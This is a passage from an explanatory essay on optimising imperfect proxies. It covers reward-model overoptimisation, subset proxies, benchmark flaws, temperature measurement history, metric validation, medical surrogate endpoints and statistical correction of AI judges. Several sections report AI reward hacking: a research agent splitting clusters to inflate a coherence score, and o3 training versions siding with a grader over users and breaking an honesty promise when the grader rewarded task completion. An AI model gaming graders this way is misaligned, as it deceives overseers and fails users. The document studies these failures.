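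Light tails guarantee success only if the error is also independent of the target, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They describe a case in which the proxy is wrong only for mediocre items, those with target values between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. If these errors are large enough, nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre items, whose target values cannot exceed 1 however high they score.

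### Features that the proxy ignores

The selection effect comes from measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies subset proxies, which can be free of such error but leave out some of the features people value. In its model, people value several features of the world and want more of each. Each feature has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. An optimiser then maximises a subset proxy.

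If the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy ignores is at its minimum there. This can be proved by contradiction. If an ignored feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy measures. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. No feature can fall below 0, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best ranking gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser raises those two to about 7.1 each and the other two drop to 0, which reduces the total to 14.1.

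*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a real case of the same pattern. An AI research agent sorted items into a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on how coherent the clusters were. It found that making more, smaller clusters raised the score, and it kept splitting them until the deep levels of the hierarchy contained only single items, which made the hierarchy unusable. The operators limited the number of levels and added another metric, but in 15 runs the agent never met the requirements for coherence, purity and cluster size at the same time.

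An ignored feature can fall to its minimum without disaster if it matters little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, moving far enough in any direction leaves the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total value below any chosen level, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough. This typically happens because each further gain in a measured feature is worth less and requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

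### Neth's balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain proxy failure. His example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. The target is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources impose the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a total of 6.64. Suppose someone can measure only happiness, x, and maximises it. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the optimiser uses up spare resources before sacrificing any beauty.

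| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total (the target) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The target first rises almost to its maximum, then falls well below where it began. As happiness rises by its last quarter-point, beauty falls by two points.

When the optimiser starts at (2, 2), it ends at the same place, about (4.25, 0), but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee that optimisation does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall low enough, and here it stops at 0.

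The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth rescales x + y with an S-shaped function so that it lies between 0 and 1. This changes neither the ranking of the states nor the damage from maximising x, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where the target is highest, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
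- *Actual Balance*: in the starting state, some ignored feature is above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state. This condition holds in the example because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy leads to a state worse than the starting point. This holds when starting from (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not when starting from (2, 2). Both conditions require only a ranking of states, or even just a best state, so people who doubt that value can be measured exactly can use them too.

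Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. It stipulates that losing the ignored feature would be worse than the status quo, and the theorem adds only that optimisation will lose it. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition holds in a given case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Actual Balance holds there if no number of papers can make up for their having no significance, and the department's current papers have some significance.

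All these results describe where optimisation ends in the long run but not how fast it gets there, so the target could start to fall after a week or a century. Someone who walks more to raise a daily step count may get healthier for decades. Neth accepts this limit, and his conditions also allow the target to fall from the start. Predicting the timing requires assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

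### The rise and fall of reward-model scores

The best-known measurements of this timing come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as the target. They also used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies.

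They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed

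best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α terms describe the initial gain and the β terms the growing damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and falls back to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain disappears only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, because it searches only among answers the original model would already write. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further away.

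Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The simple selection effect cannot explain the fall, because under that effect the expected target always rises with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the target, so that the answers the proxy overrated most were also bad ones. The study is also limited because the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the curves show how one model departs from another.

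*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula adds the amount of preference data as a variable and accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. A developer could use such a formula to judge how much more optimisation a given increase in data would justify.

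### Models that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model pursues. During training, a program called a grader scores the model's work, and the score serves as a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave the same way as one that tries to do what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a grader's preferences or users' preferences. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code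 in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over users'.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that they had simply absorbed the documents better. However, the trend was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

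Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
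|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. It could therefore score very well on an ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader, even though its honesty depended largely on that grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute the trend to the fact that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training task. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results apply to the kinds of coding tasks tested.

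### SWE-bench Verified

Developers also optimise for benchmark scores, because they compete on them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had removed unsuitable problems from an earlier version, and it became a standard test for new models.

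In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit that found flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that o3 had often failed. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for fixes for bugs that the description did not mention.

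The auditors chose problems that o3 had failed, so the flawed share of the whole benchmark is smaller than 59.4 per cent. But that percentage of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the other problems would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9. The remaining differences between top models could therefore depend largely on which of them passed unfair tests.

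Some models passed those tests because they had seen the answers, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions in detail. This is the causal mechanism, because seeing the solutions raises a model's score without making it a better programmer, even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

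FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, evaluates whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. A maintainer would not reject a good repair over a function's name, but might well reject an unreadable one that passes every test. This standard is closer to what software teams want, but it is still a proxy, because a maintainer can approve a change that causes trouble a year later.

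### When optimising a proxy works

Optimisation is safe if the proxy is nearly right about every option the optimiser could choose. If the proxy is never wrong by more than e, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a small error on every option is different from a small error on tested examples. The homework proxy was wrong by at most 0.1 in the range the school had seen, but by 10 at ten hours.

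The error also has to be small compared with what is at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little credit for a means to a goal. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points each time it reaches the goal and then needs about 1,000 steps to reach it again, so the goal yields about 1 point per step. Suppose the proxy also wrongly awards 50 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step spent at a halfway stage. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at that stage for ever, because it earns fifty times as much per step there as it would by pursuing the goal.

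A bounded reward prevents the extreme scores that heavy-tailed errors produce. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games limit each change in score to between −1 and 1, which Kwa and colleagues cite as a case where a limit can be harmless. The same limit would ruin a program that trades shares, because a catastrophic loss would count the same as a small one.

When a proxy ignores some features, the effect of optimising it depends largely on whether those features compete with the measured ones. Neth gives a case in which they compete but the proxy still works. The target is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below 0, maximising y gives x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best state for the target because each unit of y is worth two units of x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an optimiser leaves the ignored features unchanged, a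 suitably chosen proxy rises by exactly as much as the target. They also show that small improvements are safe when the optimiser wastes no resources and the proxy covers the features that currently add most to the target for the resources they use.

Adding measurements can also help. Yang and colleagues trained image generators on Fréchet distances from three networks at once, and voters preferred these generators to the originals. A generator that exploits a quirk of one network gains little if the other two do not share it. Optimising generative perplexity would fail however carefully it was done, because a generator that writes the same text every time achieves the lowest possible value.

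In many other cases, including Gao's reward models, moderate optimisation helps but further optimisation does harm, so the result depends on stopping in time. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because the gold model scored the answers at every stage. A developer watching only the proxy score would have seen it still rising at that point.

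## How to test a proxy when the target cannot be measured

Gao and colleagues could tell when their proxy had stopped helping because they used a larger model as the target. Most people have no such model. For example, they use a score for image quality only because they can't measure image quality directly, so they can't check the score against it, a problem physicists once had with temperature.

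### Thermometers before temperature

A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, Y, but its user wants to know the temperature, X. She needs a law, X = f(Y), to convert one to the other, but nobody can test that law without already knowing X. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, shows that the problem mattered in practice. Makers marked mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but the thermometers disagreed in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

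In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. They couldn't check the mixtures' true temperature without a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

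In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test: thermometers of the same type should agree with each other, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed because the glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in crystal read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers passed. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. His test needed no theory of heat and assumed little more than that a real property has only one value in a given situation.

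Thermometers can pass Regnault's test by agreeing with each other and still be wrong. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees, so two identical water thermometers would agree even though their readings fell as the room warmed through that range. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

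Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. They first built instruments that agreed roughly with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted the instruments over their hands. NYU gives a small example. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the temperature of the vessel affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose the right answer is 60 degrees and the vessel takes a quarter as much heat to warm as the liquids do. A vessel at 50 gives a reading of 58, a vessel at 58 gives 59.6, and the next round gives 59.9. Each round removes four fifths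 of the remaining error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the circle is not vicious, because people refine the concept and its measurement together. The problem seems hopeless only if we require a starting point without assumptions.

### Can the method work for quality?

Regnault's test assumes that there is one right answer. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, argues that this holds for temperature but not for quality of life. Repeated correction gave physicists a theory of heat and definite temperature values, but people in new circumstances can always ask new questions about what a good life includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt similarly think that concepts such as poverty have too many sides for a single metric to capture.

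Image quality probably belongs in this group. One metric may give a higher score to a generator with realistic but similar images, while another gives a higher score to one with varied but blurry images. Both metrics may be accurate because they measure different qualities, whereas if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Researchers can partly address this by splitting the target into "realism" and "variety". These terms are still vague, but each is more likely than "quality" to have a single answer.

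Another part of the method, checking a measure against obvious cases, carries over more easily. People can tell that random noise is a bad photograph of a dog without a measure of quality, just as they could tell that boiling water is hotter than ice without a theory.

### Inputs with known answers

A proxy should give bad scores to inputs everyone agrees are bad, and should not rank worse inputs above ones everyone agrees are good. Generative perplexity fails this test because it scores a repeated list of common words better than fluent text. FID also fails because it ranks some generators above real photographs.

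The most systematic tests of this kind are in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, a position paper by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025). It tests six pairs of metrics, with one metric in each pair for fidelity (how realistic the generated items are) and one for diversity (how much of the real variety they cover). Most of the metrics draw a ball around each item in one set, real or generated, just large enough to reach a few of its neighbours in that set, and check which items from the other set fall inside. The paper lists six requirements for any metric of generated data.

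| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The metric measures something people want to know, explains how real and generated data differ, or correlates with a measure that is too impractical to use |
| Settings | It has few adjustable settings, and their effects are clear |
| Data | It needs less data than people have (the tests allow 1,000 items) |
| Bounds | It has clear best and worst values |
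| Invariance | It ignores changes that don't affect quality, such as a switch from metres to feet |
| Computation | It runs in a reasonable time |

Räisä and colleagues tested the metrics with checks taken mostly from earlier papers, plus a few of their own. Each check compares two simple artificial distributions, one standing for the real data and the other for the synthetic data, and has precise rules for passing. In one check, the real data form ten clusters and the synthetic data gradually lose nine of them. Diversity should fall, but fidelity should stay high because every remaining item is realistic. The table shows how many metrics behaved correctly in some of the checks, ignoring whether they also reached the right best and worst values.

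| Check | Fidelity metrics that passed | Diversity metrics that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The synthetic data move away from the real data | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with one extreme outlier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Nine of ten clusters fade out together | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| One wide blob replaces two clusters | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The data differ in one feature and match in many others | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
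| Whole numbers replace continuous values | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The 15 checks had 30 pass marks in total, because most checks tested more than one requirement. The best metric, density, scored 18, and the other 11 scored between 9 and 13. No metric gave stable results with 1,000 items, and some were still changing at around 10,000.

The failures on a single differing feature occur because nearly all these metrics rely on straight-line distance, which adds up the squared differences over every feature. Suppose two items have 1,000 features that vary in the same way, each adding about 2 to the squared distance, for a total of about 2,000. A large difference of 5 in one more feature adds only 25.

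Räisä and colleagues argue that toy distributions are a useful test even if real data look nothing like them, because only invented data come with a known right answer and a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be useful. The conclusion that all the metrics are flawed is therefore weaker than it sounds, and the list of where each one fails is more valuable. Improved precision, for example, is a poor choice for data with outliers but one of the better choices for detecting missing clusters.

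In some checks the right answer was unclear because "diversity" has more than one meaning. If the synthetic data spread far beyond the real data, they cover the real data's full range, but few synthetic items land where most of the real ones are. Räisä and colleagues could defend either a high or a low diversity score in this case, so they accepted both as long as the metric was consistent.

### Graded damage

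Heusel's tests with blurred and swirled photographs checked whether FID rose as the damage increased. This is a weak test, because a score that dropped only from 1 to 0.99 when noise replaced half the images would also pass, though nobody would notice the drop. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) propose that the score should fall by x when a share x of the images is bad. A score of 0.8 would then mean that the set is as good as a mixture of 80 per cent real images and 20 per cent bad ones. When they added bad images to sets of small photographs, the existing metrics of coverage (their term for diversity) did not fall in this way.

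Density counts how many balls around real images contain each generated image, divides by a constant, and averages the results. In an example from Salvy and colleagues, two good images score 1.5 each and a bad one scores 0, so the average is 1, a perfect score. They cap each image's score at 1, which lowers the average to 2/3 and reveals the bad image. They also shrink the unusually large balls that form around real outliers.

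The new metrics passed the proportional test and, according to Salvy and colleagues, also do well on the checks that Räisä's group used. These results are less impressive because the metrics' designers knew the tests. The correction for coverage also assumes that a bad image falls outside every ball, but a face with mismatched earrings could easily fall inside one and count as good.

### Changes that should not matter

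A good score should also stay the same when nothing important has changed. Çağlar and Temizel (June 2026) tested this with satellite images in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*. They altered real images of Türkiye and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the altered images and a separate set of real ones. They also asked 88 people whether an image and its altered copy showed the same place.

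| Change | Correct answers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.09 |
| Flipped | 92% | 2.33 |
| Rotated by up to 45 degrees | 94% | 36.51 |
| Noise added | 79% | 54.98 |
| Several changes combined | 57% | 89.86 |

Rotating the images hardly affected people's judgments, but it raised FID to more than 17 times its original value. A satellite image has no natural "up", so a rotated one is still valid. Çağlar and Temizel suspect that Inception's features are sensitive to direction because the network learned them from ordinary photographs. Part of the rise could have another cause, since turning a square picture can leave empty corners, and their rotation also shifted and rescaled the image. The comparison is also indirect, because people judged whether they recognised a place, while FID compares whole sets of images.

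### Agreement between different proxies

Regnault compared thermometers of one type, which could all share a fault. A stronger test is to compare proxies that rest on different assumptions. Çağlar and Temizel did this with three measures of the same satellite images. The first was FID, and the second was people's ratings of the images' realism from 1 to 5. For the third, they trained six networks on the images to label every point of a real satellite picture as forest, water, buildings and so on. The last column gives the networks' average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels.

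| Training images | FID | Realism | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.09 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 16.85 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.23 | 2.96 | 54.3 |
| Real and StyleGAN3 | 12.12 | 3.49 | 77.7 |
| Real and U-Net GAN | 21.27 | 3.25 | 77.6 |

Çağlar and Temizel conclude that neither FID nor human opinion can replace a direct test of usefulness, but their results support a narrower claim. FID ranked the sets of images correctly by usefulness when the networks learned from a single set, but not when they learned from a mixture. Adding the U-Net GAN's images to the real ones made FID ten times worse but raised the F1 score by about a point. FID describes a set of images and doesn't measure what new images would add to the ones the developer already had, which is what she needed to know.

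Human opinion also changed with the question. People most often preferred a version of Stable Diffusion when they saw images beside the map each generator was meant to follow, but they rated its images the least realistic when they saw them alone.

Agreement between tests can also mislead. Psychologists expect a test to correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with tests of different ones (discriminant validity). This is hard to check with language models because larger models do better at almost everything. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with model size and otherwise have nothing in common. They will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, which looks like strong evidence that they measure the same ability.

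*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found this problem in scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The usual statistical method for finding the abilities behind a set of test scores produced one dominant "ability" that seemed to be mostly model size. Kearns instead used a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant "ability" then disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws did.

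### How often benchmark designers run such tests

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. 35.2 per cent compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

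The review gives eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure only that ability.
3. Choose representative tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the answers.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity.

The AIME illustrates why the tasks in a test should be representative of the target. Students take this mathematics exam without a calculator, so its questions use convenient numbers. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

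Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its designers presented as a test of informal reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misread the text, reasoned badly or made a slip in arithmetic, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning.

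### Why correlation is not enough

Unlike people who build image generators, medical researchers can measure their target directly, for example by counting deaths. But this takes years, so many trials instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

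A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that it should capture the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment she received should not help us predict her true outcome any better. The treatment must also affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the true outcome must depend on the surrogate, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out.

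An invented trial shows how a proxy can mislead when Prentice's condition fails. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with irregular heartbeats die, compared with 4 per cent of patients without them. Irregular heartbeats persist in 20 per cent of patients on a drug and 80 per cent of patients on a placebo. If Prentice's condition holds, the risk of death depends only on whether a patient has irregular heartbeats, so 5.2 per cent of patients die on the drug and 8.8 per cent on the placebo. Now suppose the drug also does unrelated damage that adds 5 percentage points to the risk for everyone who takes it. Deaths on the drug rise to 10.2 per cent, more than on the placebo. Yet the drug still suppresses irregular heartbeats, and in both groups patients without them are more likely to survive.

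Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Doctors also had a plausible explanation for the link. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled with blood, and such beats can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Doctors therefore often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats.

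The trial's design favoured these drugs, since it randomised only patients whose extra beats they had been shown to suppress. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

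Checking Prentice's condition requires measuring the true outcome in at least one trial, so it cannot validate a surrogate when that outcome can never be measured. The condition is also specific to each treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for the next. A surrogate that satisfies the condition still may not lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome.

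The condition is still useful for testing other proxies. For FID, the "treatment" is the way developers built or trained the generator. Once we know a generator's FID, knowing its design should not help us predict how real its images look. But Stein and colleagues found that images from diffusion models often fooled people more than images from GANs with better FID scores, so knowing the design does help.

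### What a passed test allows

Passing these tests justifies trusting a proxy for the kinds of input the testers used. Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340 degrees, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. At higher temperatures people used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted by NYU, judged that the main strength of these standards was "their agreement with each other".

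A metric's test results apply to the level of optimisation at which it was tested. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers correctly has been tested only on those, so developers need to test it again once a chatbot has trained against it for long enough to write unusual ones.

When a proxy fails a test, that result also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. It argues, however, that doctors wrongly extended the warning to people with other heart diseases, whom the trial had not studied. CAST also did not show that the drug was safe for those patients.

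## How to make decisions with an imperfect proxy

A school authority may know that its tests reward coaching and still have to decide this year which schools to help. It can rely on the test marks anyway, leave the schools as they are, or pay for a better measure of education, such as classroom inspections.

### What the proxy costs

Neth defines two losses for comparing these options. The *ideal proxy loss* is the target's value in the best achievable state minus its value in the state that maximises the proxy. The *actual proxy loss* replaces the best achievable state with the status quo. His Minimal Balance condition makes the ideal loss positive, and his Actual Balance condition makes the actual loss positive.

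In his example about happiness and beauty, the best state is worth 6.64 and maximising happiness leads to one worth 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4. For people who start with 3 units of each, the actual loss is 1.75. For people who start with 2 of each, it is −0.25, so maximising happiness leaves them slightly better off than they were, though much worse off than they could be.

Under Neth's rule, finding and maximising the target is better than maximising the proxy if doing so reduces value by less than the ideal loss, which is how much worse the proxy's best state is than the target's. The rule does not cover the option of doing nothing. Suppose people start with 3 units of each, which gives a value of 6, and taking beauty into account would reduce the final value by 1. They would end up with 5.64, which is better than the 4.25 from maximising the proxy but worse than doing nothing.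 For them, measurement is the best option only if it reduces value by less than 0.64, the gap between the best state and the status quo.

Nobody can calculate these losses exactly, because both depend on the target, but a rough guess is often enough. An education authority can justify weeks of inspections to decide whether to close a school, but not to decide which school gets a new projector. People can also often measure the target well in a few cases and use the proxy for the rest, although the rule treats measurement as all or nothing.

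### Correcting a cheap score with a few trusted ones

Suppose a company's chatbot has answered 10,000 customer questions, and a language model acting as a judge passes 80 per cent of the answers. Staff check a random sample of 200 and pass 70 per cent, while the judge passes 78 per cent of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80 − 8 = 72 per cent. This is higher than the staff's 70 per cent because the judge's lower pass rate on the sample suggests that those 200 answers were slightly worse than the rest.

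Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. If f is the judge's score, y the trusted score, N the number of answers with only a judge's score and n the number with both, then

estimate = (average f over the N answers) − (average of f − y over the n answers),

with a 95 per cent margin of error of

± 1.96 √(Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N).

The formula assumes two separate sets of answers, but the overlap in the example makes almost no difference. Since N is large, the margin depends mainly on n and on how much the judge's errors vary from one answer to the next. If a judge marked every answer exactly 8 points too high on a 100-point scale, subtracting 8 would fix every score. Errors in pass-or-fail verdicts cannot be this uniform, so the number of disagreements matters.

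| Method | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 80% | ± 0.8 |
| Staff alone, 200 answers | 70% | ± 6.4 |
| Corrected, if judge and staff disagree on 24 of the 200 | 72% | ± 4.7 |
| Corrected, if they disagree on 76 of the 200 | 72% | ± 8.5 |

The judge alone gives the most precise estimate but the least accurate. Even if it marked a million answers, the corrected estimate's margin of error would still be 4.7 points. When the judge and the staff disagree on 76 answers, using the corrected estimate is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the staff's own. The weights depend on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the staff's. The corrected estimate gets a weight of about 0.77 with 24 disagreements and about 0.02 with 76.

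The method works with any judge, but it assumes that the staff checked a random sample and that the judge was not tuned on their verdicts. A judge tuned on the same 200 answers would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the margin would be too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems instead treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. Researchers who do this when planning a study collect too few trusted labels, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

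The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the staff but keeps any bias that the staff have. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out that annotation teams often use agreement among annotators as a proxy for the truth, and that a single true answer may not exist. If the staff all like polite answers that don't solve the customer's problem, 72 per cent is a good estimate of how often the staff approve of an answer, but not of how often an answer helps the customer.

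### How many human labels a judge can save

Companies use automatic judges because human labels are expensive. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the saving. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then n human labels combined with any number of judge's verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels on their own. They also proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging. In that case a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

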